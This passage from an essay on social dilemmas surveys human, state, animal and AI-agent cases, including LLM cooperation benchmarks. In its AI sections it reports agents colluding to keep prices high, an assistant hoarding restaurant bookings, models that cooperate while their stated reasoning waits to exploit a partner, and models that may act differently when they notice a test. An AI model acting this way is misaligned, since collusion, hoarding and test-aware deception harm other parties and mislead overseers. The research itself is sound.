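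Concrete scenarios have produced both higher and lower figures. Fischer, Avrashi and Givon (2024), in *Subjective game structures*, report that 22 to 32 percent of the games in Halevy's negotiation scenarios were Prisoner's Dilemmas. In their own study they found less than 3 percent. They invented eight conflicts, most of them between countries, tribes or ethnic groups, and assigned each of 141 participants in Israel to one side of two of them. Participants then did the following:

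1. They wrote down two courses of action for their own side and two for the opponent, which gave four possible outcomes.
2. They described five consequences of each outcome for each side.
3. They rated the consequences by choosing pictures, such as a tree with more or fewer leaves. An earlier group had scored the pictures, so Fischer and colleagues could convert the choices into payoffs.

In 61 percent of the resulting games, a single outcome was best for both sides, compared with the 25 percent expected if payoffs were random. The share of such games was highest, at 84 percent, when two countries were deciding whether to sign a trade agreement and each owned a resource it could use only with the other's help. It was lowest, at 42 percent, when a stateless people sought independence from a powerful country. Another 23 percent of the games were in a class that includes Chicken. In games of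 this class, at least one side is unhappy with the likely outcome and can do something about it.

Fischer and colleagues call games with a shared best outcome "no conflict games", which is misleading here because the category includes the Stag Hunt, where cooperation can still fail. The tiny share of Prisoner's Dilemmas and the gap between it and Halevy's figure are more informative. Fischer and colleagues think the gap comes from the method. Halevy's participants filled in a table with options fixed by the researchers, whereas theirs could choose the options and had to think through the consequences first. If they are right, some negotiations may look like Prisoner's Dilemmas partly because someone else chose the options.

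The new method has its own problems. Participants repeated the task about a week later, and in three of the eight scenarios, each person's two games were no more alike than random pairs of games. Participants apparently had no settled view of which game those conflicts were. All the conflicts were also fictitious, and each participant supplied the payoffs for both sides, so an opponent who secretly preferred exploitation would appear only if the participant imagined one.

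### Contracts and tariffs

The evidence about companies and states is more indirect than the evidence about people, who can answer seven surveys a day. How often companies face such dilemmas depends largely on whether the count includes the law's effects. A firm that has received a delivery could gain by not paying, and a supplier that has been paid could gain by sending shoddy goods. Because of courts and reputations, very little trade is a Prisoner's Dilemma, though a great deal of it would be without them. Competition law has the opposite effect, since it forbids rivals to agree on prices and so keeps them in a dilemma for their customers' benefit. Court cases show that some firms escape the dilemma by forming cartels anyway, but these cases include only the cartels that were caught.

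Tariffs are a standard textbook example of a Prisoner's Dilemma between states. The argument works best for two large economies. When a large country taxes an import, it buys less, which lowers the price that foreign sellers receive, so they bear part of the tax. Each country may then gain from a tariff whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both have tariffs than if neither does.

A small country can't move world prices in this way. Its tariff falls mainly on its own consumers, so a government that wants to maximise national income does best to keep trade free whatever its neighbours do. Governments that depend on the support of protected industries may instead prefer tariffs on both sides to free trade, which makes the game a Deadlock with no missed mutual gain. The same pair of tariffs could therefore come from either a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Deadlock.

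Some scholars of international relations, usually called realists, add that states care about doing better than their rivals as well as about doing well. This can turn a milder dilemma into a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Stag Hunt where a shared stag is worth 4 and a hare 3, suppose each side also gains k for every unit it is ahead and loses k for every unit it is behind. Mutual cooperation (R) still brings 4 and mutual defection 3, because neither side is ahead. Defecting against a cooperator (T) now brings 3 + 3k, and cooperating against a defector brings −3k. Once k exceeds 1/3, T is greater than R and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Whether two states face a Prisoner's Dilemma can therefore depend on k, which outsiders cannot observe directly.

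### The nuclear arms race

The nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union is probably the most famous supposed Prisoner's Dilemma between states. In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, the psychologist Scott Plous (1985) checked whether it was one by looking for evidence of what the decision makers preferred. He used survey data from the US Senate and, because he couldn't survey the Soviet leadership, stand-ins for the Soviet political elite. He also reviewed public declarations from both countries. He concluded that each side had a different picture of the game's payoffs, and that neither picture matched the real preferences.

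Plous called this a perceptual dilemma. In *The Nuclear Arms Race*, Plous (1993) gives three conditions for it:

- Both sides prefer mutual arms reductions to every other outcome.
- Both want above all to avoid disarming while the other side arms.
- Each believes that the other side would most like to arm alone.

Under the first two conditions, each side ranks mutual cooperation (R) best and cooperating alone (S) worst, as in a Stag Hunt. Under the third, each side believes the other would rather defect while its partner cooperates, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. A government with these beliefs expects its rival to arm, so it arms too. The rival reasons the same way and takes the new missiles as proof of bad intentions.

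To an outside observer, this looks just like a Prisoner's Dilemma, but here a state that disarms first gives the other side a reason to change its mind. Plous recommends a clear series of disarmament steps with a time limit, which would also cap the loss if he has misjudged the other side.

Plous's evidence for the Soviet preferences is the weak point in his argument. A government that secretly hoped to arm alone would still have declared that it wanted mutual disarmament, because the declaration was easy to make and might have made its opponent less wary. Senators may also prefer to sound peaceful in a survey. For the 1993 article, Plous asked members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset to estimate what the American and Soviet leaders wanted, but they were outsiders guessing. In another Australian survey, of federal parliamentarians, a chamber of commerce, the army and peace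 groups, respondents saw a Prisoner's Dilemma more often than a perceptual one, contrary to his view.

Plous accepts that the superpowers' preferences resembled a Prisoner's Dilemma for much of the Cold War, but argues that the perceptual dilemma had become the better model by the time he wrote. So even the best-known example may have changed from one game to another while both sides kept their weapons. The arms race seems to have been a social dilemma for much of its history, though apparently nobody has firmly established which kind. When such fears lead to war also depends on the balance of power.

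### Fish and viruses

Researchers can measure any animal's evolutionary success by its number of surviving offspring, so they don't have to ask about preferences. This should make Prisoner's Dilemmas easier to identify, yet biologists have confirmed very few. Fischer and colleagues write that the game is uncommon in the field.

One reason is that all four payoffs are hard to measure. In 1987 the biologist Manfred Milinski studied sticklebacks, small fish that approach a predator in pairs to inspect it. He used mirrors to simulate a companion that either kept up or hung back, and the fish went closer to the predator when the companion seemed to keep up. This looked like cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. But to show that the payoffs have the order that a Prisoner's Dilemma requires, someone would have to measure how well a fish does when both inspect, when neither does, when it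 inspects alone and when only its companion does.

Differences between individuals also make strict Prisoner's Dilemmas less common, as the biologist Dominic Johnson and two colleagues stressed in 2002. Hungry and well-fed animals, or young and old ones, don't get the same benefit from the same act, but the game requires both players to rank the outcomes in a particular order. If 40 percent of animals had that ranking at any moment and they met at random, only 16 percent of pairs would be playing the game. The same arithmetic applies to people and companies, though a pair with mixed rankings can still end up in a bad equilibrium.

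Paul Turner and Lin Chao did find a case that has the right ranking, in a laboratory experiment in 1999 with a virus called phi-6 that infects bacteria. When several of these viruses enter the same cell, they share the proteins that each of them helps to make. A virus can gain by contributing less and using more of the common supply. Turner and Chao let the virus evolve with so many viruses per bacterium that they often had to share, and a selfish type took over. They then measured how well each type reproduced in the company of the other, counting the original type among its own kind as 1:

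| | Mostly among cooperators | Mostly among defectors |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperator (original type)** | 1 | 0.65 |
| **Defector (evolved type)** | 1.99 | 0.83 |

Defectors do better in both columns, so they spread, and the population's relative growth rate falls from 1 to 0.83. The payoffs follow the order T > R > P > S but don't meet the stricter turn-taking condition, since T + S is 2.64 and 2R is only 2. It isn't clear, though, that adding relative growth rates means much for a virus. In a 2003 follow-up, Turner and Chao grew the original virus in conditions that kept the lines apart and gave cooperation a chance to evolve. The payoffs changed, and Turner and Chao predicted that the new cooperators and the selfish type would coexist, as in Chicken.

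### Frequent and serious dilemmas

A small share of interactions can account for most of the harm. Suppose a person has 125 minor conflicts of interest a year, about the rate in the Dutch study, and loses the equivalent of 2 euros in each because the two sides fail to cooperate. These conflicts cost the person 250 euros a year. If the same person also loses 20,000 euros in an inheritance dispute once every ten years, those disputes cost 2,000 euros a year on average. That is eight times the cost of the minor conflicts, although the inheritance disputes make up less than one in a thousand of the person's conflicts.

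Experience sampling would almost never catch such a dispute. If one arises every ten years per person, 284 people would be expected to have about half a case between them in one week, and the survey would record it only if it was the last thing to happen before a message arrived. Columbus and colleagues did consider whether conflicts might be rare but important. In a pilot study, they asked participants how important each situation was and found that importance was unrelated to conflict. This is useful evidence about ordinary weeks, but it can't settle anything about divorces or bankruptcies, let alone arms races.

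The surveys also leave out dilemmas with no particular person on the other side, which include many of the best-known problems of shared resources. Gerpott and colleagues mention paying taxes and conserving resources as ways people affect their fellow citizens. Someone who drives to work or underpays tax may be defecting against millions of people, but is unlikely to report it as a situation with another person.

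Balliet, Molho and colleagues (2021), in *Prosocial and punishment behaviors in everyday life*, point out that experimenters have concentrated on strangers with conflicting interests, no shared history and no future together, because cooperation is hardest to explain there. In the Dutch sample, high-conflict encounters with strangers made up about 1.3 percent of reports, and some of those strangers will have met again. The number of papers on the Prisoner's Dilemma therefore doesn't show how common it is. The experimental findings may not carry over to the other 98 percent or so of social life, though Balliet and colleagues don't object to studying hard cases, and someone who worries about disasters has good reason to study them first.

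Like laws and contracts, the ways people habitually respond to norm violations resolve many dilemmas before a survey can count them. Balliet and colleagues describe a diary study in which 257 Dutch participants recorded 1,507 violations of social norms. People who witnessed the violations confronted the offenders, avoided them or gossiped about them. In another study, participants who heard that someone they knew was untrustworthy came to value that person less and became less willing to help them. People who expect this treatment have less to gain from defecting, so they may see little conflict in the situation and rate it a 2 on the conflict scale.

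A low rate of conflict in the Netherlands is therefore good evidence about people who live under such rules and know each other's reputations, but much weaker evidence about parties who can't be sued or shamed, as is sometimes true of states and may be true of AI agents. The underlying payoffs matter more for these parties, and nobody has counted how often those payoffs form a dilemma.

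## How often AI agents face such dilemmas, and what they do

AI agents that buy, negotiate or drive for different owners often lack the courts and reputations that resolve most human dilemmas. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, divide the ways such agents can fail as a group as follows:

- Miscoordination: agents with the same goal fail to achieve it.
- Conflict: agents with partly different goals end up with a wasteful (Pareto-inefficient) outcome.
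- Collusion: agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as when rival sellers' software keeps prices high.

The division is based on agents' goals rather than payoff tables, so conflict includes failures in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and Chicken. Agents with identical goals can't be in a Prisoner's Dilemma, though they can get stuck in the worse of two equilibria. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as agents get better at communicating and predicting each other. They don't expect the same for conflict and collusion, where greater capability may even make outcomes worse.

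### Agents with almost the same goals

A small difference in goals can create a dilemma. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes two agents that each provide part of a service. Each chooses a quality level from 0 to 7, and the service is only as good as its worse part. Both agents value the quality of the service, but the one that provides the lower quality also gets a bonus of 4, which they split equally if they choose the same level.

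If both choose 7, each gets 9. An agent that drops to 6 makes the service worse by 1 but takes the whole bonus, so it gets 10 and its partner gets 6. The partner then does best by dropping to 5, and the undercutting continues until both choose a quality of 0 and get 2 each. This is the game's only equilibrium. Game theorists call this game the Traveler's Dilemma.

An agent that undercuts its partner by one step loses one step's worth of points and gains half the bonus, so whether it comes out ahead depends on how small the steps are. Conitzer's *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us* uses a scale from 0 to 100 with steps of 10 and a bonus of 22. With those numbers, an agent that undercuts a perfect partner by one step gains only 1 point overall and makes the service 10 points worse. With steps of 1, any bonus above 2 would give the agent a net gain.

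Coarser choices can remove the temptation. If the agents in the original game could choose only 7 or 0, the payoffs would be R = 9, T = 4, P = 2 and S = 0. This is a Stag Hunt, in which two agents that trusted each other would both choose 7. A choice between only 7 and 6 would instead be a Prisoner's Dilemma. A pass-or-fail quality standard might therefore prevent the decline without changing what either agent wants.

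The example shows that nearly aligned agents can still do badly together, but it doesn't show how often real agents have such a bonus. An owner who noticed the bonus could remove it, especially if they ran both agents.

### Buying, driving and bidding

The table gives made-up payoffs for some situations that agents with different owners could face.

| Situation | Cooperate or defect | T | R | P | S | Ranking |
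|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haggling over a gain of 40 euros | Be flexible or hold out for 30 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 10 | Chicken |
| Swapping goods by post | Send the goods or send junk | 16 | 10 | 6 | 0 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Publishing reusable code | Publish it or keep it private | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Bidding for an advertising slot | Bid 2 or bid 5 | 5 | 4 | 2.5 | 0 | Prisoner's Dilemma |

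Haggling is mostly a bargaining problem. If a buyer's agent would pay up to 100 euros and a seller's agent would accept as little as 60, any price in between is better for both than no deal, but they disagree about which price is best. Two flexible agents split the 40 euros between their limits equally, while a flexible agent settles for 10 if the other holds out for 30. If both hold out, there is no deal. The payoffs are ranked as in Chicken, but the game just fails the formal test for a social dilemma, which requires 2R to be greater than T + S, because both equal 40. A lopsided price doesn't reduce the agents' total gain, so they lose out together only when they miss a deal.

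The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, argues that real-world problems often have several cooperative outcomes, and that the parties disagree about which to choose. It tested LOLA, a learning method that accounts for how the other agent learns. Agents from separate training runs cooperated in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but often reached outcomes that were bad for both in a Battle game, where the players disagree about how to coordinate. Agents that pass a test based on the Prisoner's Dilemma may therefore still fail at bargaining.

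After two agents agree on a deal, each may gain by breaking it. In the swap, each side values its own item at 6 and the other's at 10, so an agent that sends junk ends up with both items, worth 16. Like the operator of the network link, the platform can remove the dilemma, in this case by checking the goods before passing them on.

Sharing computing power can have the same structure as sharing a network link, with each agent reserving more than it needs in case others do the same. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town and cancels most of the bookings later. A cancellation fee would stop this, but agents don't yet have many such rules. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) lists protocols that determine whether an agent can reach a resource, can pay and is who it claims to be, but none of them determines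 who gets the resource when many agents want it.

Agents that write shared code can face several different games. Suppose each of two agents can write and publish a reusable tool that is worth 2 to each of them and takes effort worth 3 to write. Publishing leaves an agent 1 worse off whatever the other does, but if both publish, each gains 1. If a tool takes effort worth only 1, each agent publishes for its own benefit and there is no dilemma. A bug in a shared library creates a different game because only one agent has to fix it. If the fix is worth 5 to each agent and takes effort worth 2, an agent does best to fix the bug if the other won't and to wait if the other will, much as in Chicken.

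Agents, unlike people, may also be able to read each other's code. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two charitable funds, each with 10,000 dollars left to spend. Each fund values a dollar either fund spends on climate work at 2 units, and a dollar spent cleaning up its own town at 3. Each gets 40,000 units if both support climate work and 30,000 if both clean up their towns. If only one supports climate work, it gets 20,000 and the other gets 50,000, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

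If AI programs manage the funds and can read each other's code, each fund could use a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. If either fund switched to a different program, the other fund's program would defect, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. This equilibrium is fragile because two independently written programs are unlikely to be identical. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a more robust program that cooperates unconditionally 1 percent of the time and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. The 1 percent chance keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever.

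Drivers mostly want the same thing, because a crash is far worse than a small delay. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving rules, which require drivers to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, and another on Indian rules, which require them to pull over to the left. The two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The failures were miscoordination, and neither model had anything to gain from them.

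Cars can also face a trust problem. In Conitzer's parking game, a car waiting for a space blocks another behind it. If the first car keeps waiting, it gets a payoff of 3 and the second gets 0. If the first moves aside and the second drives past, they get 4 and 1. But the second car could get 3 by taking the space, leaving the first with 0, so the first car stays where it is. Both would be better off if the first could move aside without losing the space.

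Two bidders for an advertising slot worth 10 to each would do best as a group by bidding low. If both bid 2 and a coin toss decides, each gets 4 on average, but either can win outright by bidding 5, for a profit of 5. When both bid 5, each gets 2.5 on average. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma for the bidders, but the seller benefits from the higher bids, and Hammond and colleagues call cooperation between the bidders collusion.

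### Measuring the share of dilemmas

Nobody appears to have measured what share of real interactions between AI agents are dilemmas. Cobben and colleagues' classification of listed AI risks comes closest, but it counts risks rather than interactions. Hammond and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that AI systems with partly different goals did not yet interact often. Agents are more widely used now, so a count would be more useful.

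Such a count could start with the logs that agents already produce. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) says these can include prompts, responses, written reasoning, tool call results, times and costs. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) also describes systems that record messages between agents and track who delegated a task to whom. But a log may be useless for identifying a game even if it is good enough for finding errors. In the negotiation tournament of *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026), the saved log contained the language model's own moves but not its opponent's offers, so no one could reconstruct from it how the two sides had converged on a price.

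To classify an encounter, researchers would need a record of:

- the person or company each agent acted for, and what it had asked for
- the options each agent had, including walking away
- the messages and actions of both sides
- what each side received, and how much its owner valued it
- whether the agents expected to meet again, and what the platform would have done to a cheat.

Even a complete log shows only one cell of the payoff table, because the agents made only one combination of choices. The other cells have to come from similar encounters that went differently, or from replays. *BazaarBench* (2026) has a set-up that would suit replays. It simulates 30 days of a second-hand market with 100 agents, saves the state, and restarts the market with a different model controlling 20 of the agents, while every agent keeps the same goods and history. Researchers could use the same technique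 to make one agent cheat in one run and deal honestly in another, then compare what each side received.

Mistakes in classification are a bigger problem than sample size when estimating how often dilemmas arise. If 5 percent of encounters were dilemmas, a random sample of about 1,800 would be enough to estimate that share to within one percentage point. But if the classifier caught every real dilemma and also mislabelled 10 percent of harmless encounters as dilemmas, the estimate would be 14.5 percent, nearly three times the true share. People hired to recognise Prisoner's Dilemmas have made mistakes far more often than that.

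### Playing once

There is much more evidence about what agents do in dilemmas than about how often they face them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a study by Fontana and colleagues in which three language models played the Prisoner's Dilemma against opponents that defected at different rates. All three were at least as cooperative as the typical person. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were especially forgiving, but the newer Llama 3 exploited its opponents unless they always cooperated.

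More recent models usually defect when they play once. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested six models on these four games:

- a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the other 2
- a Traveler's Dilemma with prices from 2 to 5 dollars
- a trust game, in which one player can invest and the other can keep the proceeds
- a three-player game in which each contribution to a common fund costs its giver more than the giver gets back.

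The models were GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning (the step-by-step working that some models write before they answer). Each model played against itself and every other model. All except GPT-4o nearly always defected. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in the two-player games but contributed to the common fund only about 20 percent of the time.

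Earlier studies found that models trained to reason cooperate less. But Tewolde and colleagues found that Qwen3-30B and Gemini without reasoning also defected, so reasoning can't be the whole explanation. They speculate that developers train all modern models on text from reasoning models.

The instructions matter too. Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximise its own points, and a model that follows this instruction should defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once. Their result therefore shows that modern models can find the dominant strategy, but not that they would choose it if their owner asked for something else.

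Cobben and colleagues presented their 15 models with stories about weapons, elections and medicine instead of bare payoffs. On average, the models chose mutual cooperation in 47 percent of the Prisoner's Dilemmas, but individual models differed widely:

| Model | Cooperated in Prisoner's Dilemmas | Cooperated in Stag Hunts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 84% |
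| GPT-4o | 79% | 72% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77% | 79% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 26% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% |

Cobben and colleagues found no consistent relation between capability and cooperation. GPT-5.2 cooperated less than the older GPT-4o, but Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated more than the less capable Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The developer seems to matter more, presumably because of how it trains its models.

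The low cooperation rates in the Stag Hunt are worrying in a different way, because greed can't explain them when each player does best if both cooperate. GPT-5.2 also struggled to choose this better equilibrium in Tewolde and colleagues' Stag Hunt. A model that has learned to avoid being exploited may miss gains that two self-interested players could have had.

### Changing the wording or the history

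The same model can cooperate or defect depending on how researchers describe the game. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to their stories, the models chose the outcome with the highest total payoff 10.6 percentage points less often in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. The drop was between 15 and 30 points for the GPT-5 models and a few others, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o hardly changed. When the researchers removed the stories and left only the payoffs, the models defected about 91 percent of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemmas.

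Telling a model that it resembles its opponent can make it more likely to cooperate. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gave seven models a score from 0 to 100 percent for their similarity to their opponent before a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Six of them always defected at 0 percent, cooperated more as the score rose, and always cooperated at 100 percent. The seventh, GPT-4o, chose more or less at random at every score. The behavior of the six fits the argument that a player should treat its own choice as evidence of what a similar player will do, and models that reasoned for longer followed it more closely.

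This could matter a great deal, because many agents that work for different owners run on the same few models. But the effect was much weaker in games with more than two players, and some models cooperated less when the score described differences instead of similarities. The models in the experiment were also given a trustworthy score with their instructions, while a real agent would have to find out how similar its opponent was. An opponent that planned to defect would gain by exaggerating the similarity.

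The amount of history in the prompt can also affect how often a model cooperates. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports average cooperation across four social dilemmas as models saw more past rounds. When the models answered without written reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99 percent of the time with one past round in view and 25 percent with 80. Gemma-3-12B nearly always cooperated, regardless of how many rounds it saw. An agent tested on short conversations may therefore behave very differently after months with the same partner, but whether and how it changes depends on the model.

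*SODE* (2026) finds that reasoning models respond more than ordinary ones to the prospect of a long relationship. When the instructions emphasised the long run, reasoning models cooperated more steadily and took longer to defect. They also cooperated more in groups with dependable cooperators. In groups without such cooperators, reasoning models used more words related to defection when explaining their choices, while ordinary models used more words related to cooperation.

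### Adding contracts, mediators and reputations

Tewolde and colleagues also changed the rules so that even selfish players would benefit from cooperating. In one version, the same two players met repeatedly, with an 80 percent chance of another round after each one. In another, players changed partners every round but could see how their new partner had behaved before. A third version let players hand their decision to a mediator whose plan everyone knew, and a fourth let them sign contracts that moved points between them. The models themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them.

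The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, averaged over the four games. Universal defection counts as 0 percent and universal cooperation as 100 percent.

| Rules | All six models equally common | After better-paid models had spread |
|---|---|---|
| Single game | 7% | 2% |
| Changing partners, with the partner's record and those of its past partners | 23% | not calculated |
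| Changing partners, with only the partner's record | 32% | not calculated |
| Repeated game | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common. This removed the few cooperators in the single game, but with repetition, mediators or contracts it removed the models that handled the rules badly. So if owners switch to agents that earn more, cooperation could collapse or become almost universal, depending on the rules under which the agents interact.

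In theory, all of these rules can support full cooperation, so the poor results for reputation are surprising. The models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record. They also did worse when they had more information about a partner's past. Even when the games were repeated, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round of the Traveler's Dilemma and the three-player game, before they had any reason to retaliate.

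Rules that help in one game can do harm in another. Cobben and colleagues added similar arrangements to their scenario descriptions, and a trusted mediator increased the share of choices with the highest total payoff by 31 percentage points. In Chicken, however, contracts raised the share of mutual crashes from 6 to 38 percent, and messages before the game raised it to 26 percent. When a model was told that the other side would swerve, it often drove straight on. Someone who mistakes Chicken for a Prisoner's Dilemma could therefore make crashes more likely by encouraging the players to exchange promises.

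Some of the models that reason best have difficulty communicating. *M3-Bench* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models and 50 people on 24 games, from the single Prisoner's Dilemma to games with hidden roles. It scored actions, stated reasoning and messages separately from 0 to 100. On the hardest games, a reasoning version of DeepSeek V3.2 averaged 94 for its reasoning but only 58 for its messages, while people averaged 77.5 for reasoning and 84.7 for messages.

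The score for actions combines measures such as payoffs, retaliation and cooperation, so a high score may mean that a model played well rather than that it cooperated often. Claude Opus 4.5 graded the models' reasoning and was also one of the models tested, although Xie and colleagues report that their main conclusions held when they changed the judge. Scoring actions and reasoning separately is still useful, because a model may cooperate for several rounds while its stated reasoning shows that it is waiting for a chance to exploit its partner.

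### Simulated markets

Simulated markets are closer to what agents do for their owners, but defection is harder to tell from other failures there. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* describes a negotiation in which DeepSeek-R1 lost its chance of a deal on three successive simulated days because calls to the model timed out or failed with a server error, not because it held out for a better price. Someone who looked only at the results might count those days as failures to cooperate.

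Differences in skill cause other losses. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) summarises research in which agents bargained with each other in consumer markets. Some performed much better than others, and some overspent or agreed to unreasonable deals. A weak negotiator's loss may be its opponent's gain, which is bad for the weak negotiator's owner but isn't a social dilemma.

Researchers have begun to build markets that can separate these explanations. *Diagon* (2026) lets agents hire each other for tasks and compares the results with those when every agent does its own work, which shows whether trade leaves both sides better off. It also instructs some agents to be honest, adversarial or collaborative, tells agents which model family they are dealing with, or replaces agents so quickly that they can't expect to stay long. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) has customers' agents order from restaurants'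 agents and tests whether fake credentials or hidden instructions can mislead them. Such tests cover options, like deception, that a two-by-two table usually leaves out.

Agents have had more trouble with shared resources. Hammond and colleagues describe GovSim, in which Piatti and colleagues had 15 language models share a lake, a pasture and a limited capacity for pollution. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54 percent of cases. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones, but the task does let agents react to each other and vary how much they take.

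### What toy games can show about advanced agents

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* argues that experiments like these can't provide robust evidence of how advanced agents will behave in the real world. Most of the games are too simple, and in more complex ones it's hard to separate willingness to cooperate from general ability. Models react strongly to wording and have probably seen the classic games in their training data. They may also notice that they are being tested and behave differently. And because they have not been very good at pursuing goals, they may cooperate out of incompetence, which would give false reassurance.

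The warning about false reassurance has held up well. Anyone who had relied on GPT-3.5's forgiving play would have been wrong about later models. Tewolde and colleagues found cases in which GPT-4o showed the incompetence the Foundation describes, identifying the dominant action and then choosing at random to "stay unpredictable". But the newer models in their study defected when defection paid and mostly cooperated under contracts and mediators. They usually explained both choices in terms of their own payoffs, which makes those choices harder to dismiss as confusion.

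Newer evidence strengthens the objection that wording affects the results. The same models defect in 91 percent of games with bare payoffs and in about half of games with a story, so neither figure is a good forecast of what they would do in a real market. Some evidence counts against the worry that models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. Cobben and colleagues found signs of this in only 0.34 percent of the reasoning they checked, though that covers only what the models wrote down.

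Xie and colleagues defend simple games, arguing that open-ended environments mix too many influences. When a model fails in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, researchers can more easily find out whether it chose badly, misjudged its opponent or communicated poorly. This justifies using such games to find causes, but not treating their cooperation rates as predictions. The measured effect of changing one rule, such as adding a contract, is likely to carry over to a real situation better than the rates do, provided that the situation is the same kind of game.

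The Foundation would rather measure the properties that make agents cooperate or defect, such as whether an agent keeps a promise when doing so leaves it worse off, how much it values future rewards, and whether it aims to end up ahead of others. Researchers could measure each property in many different tasks, predict how agents with a given set of properties will behave together, and use simulations to check the prediction. The Foundation acknowledges that the results may be of little use if researchers overlook an important property or define one badly.

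## When defection pays between two parties who meet again

Defection pays in a Prisoner's Dilemma if the players meet once, choose independently and never learn who the other was. For the two software agents on the network link, the payoffs are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. If they share the link only once, backing off isn't worthwhile however patient they are, because there is no later round. Most real parties expect to meet again, and whether defection still pays depends largely on how much their future meetings are worth and how well each side can see what the other did.

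### A known last round

Meeting again isn't enough to sustain cooperation if both agents know which round is the last. Suppose they will share the link exactly 100 times. In the last round, neither can be punished later for defecting, so both defect. In round 99, they know that both will defect in the next round whatever they do now, so they have no reason to cooperate then either. The same reasoning applies to round 98 and so on back to the first, and each agent ends up with 100 points instead of 300. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction.

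According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument works only if both parties can calculate the exact day on which the future stops being worth protecting, and if each believes that the other has done so too. An upper limit on the number of deals isn't enough, even if it seems to give them reason to cheat each other today. The entry's example is a shopkeeper who makes at most one sale a second and will die within a thousand years, so he and his customer can work out that they will never do more than a trillion deals.

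People rarely behave as backward induction predicts. In long games of fixed length, they mostly cooperate until the last few rounds. One explanation is that backward induction works only if each player is certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. If A thinks there is a small chance that B will return cooperation, A may do best to cooperate for most of the game. Backward induction also works only if an agent that has seen 98 rounds of cooperation is still sure that its partner will defect in the 99th. An agent also gains little by defecting at the end. Against a partner that cooperates until someone defects, an agent that defects only in round 100 earns 302 points instead of 300.

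### How much future is enough

Backward induction cannot start if the players never know which round is the last. Suppose each round counts δ times as much as the one before it. This continuation weight multiplies the chance of another round by how much the players value points in that round relative to points now. If the chance is 90 percent and the players value those points at 80 percent of points now, δ is 0.72. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nash pointed out in his comments on the 1950 experiment that a fixed chance of ending is equivalent to a fixed rate of discounting.

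Suppose B uses grim trigger, which means cooperating until A defects once and then defecting for ever. A can compare two plans:

- Cooperating in every round earns R + δR + δ²R + …, which adds up to R/(1 − δ).
- Defecting from the start earns T once and P in every later round, or T + δP/(1 − δ).

The first plan is at least as good as the second if δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). For the network payoffs, this threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. If the agents don't discount the future, a δ of 0.5 means they expect to play two rounds, including the current one.

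Grim trigger is the harshest punishment available, so if it can't make steady cooperation worthwhile, no other strategy can. But the agents may still be able to take turns defecting while the other cooperates. The one cooperating gives up 1 point now but can expect 5 in the next round, which makes taking turns worthwhile once δ reaches 0.25. Each agent earns only about 2.5 points a round this way, but that is more than the 1 point from mutual defection. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, a review of laboratory experiments, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) describe some evidence that people take turns when the payoffs allow this but rule out steady cooperation.

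The threshold of 0.5 also depends on every round having the same stakes. At δ = 0.75, an agent that defects gains 2 points now and loses 2 in every later round, a loss worth 6 points today. If one round is worth more than three times as much as usual, the gain from defecting in it exceeds 6, and an agent does best to defect in that round even after years of cooperation. In an experiment by Rojas that Dal Bó and Fréchette discuss, subjects playing sellers were less likely to collude when they learned that demand would be high, and more likely to collude again when it fell.

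### The other player's strategy

So far A has known that B is using grim trigger. If B might instead defect in every round, A has to choose between two strategies without knowing which one B has chosen. These are the total payoffs at δ = 0.75, with A's payoff first:

| | B uses grim trigger | B always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses grim trigger** | 12, 12 | 3, 8 |
| **A always defects** | 8, 3 | 4, 4 |

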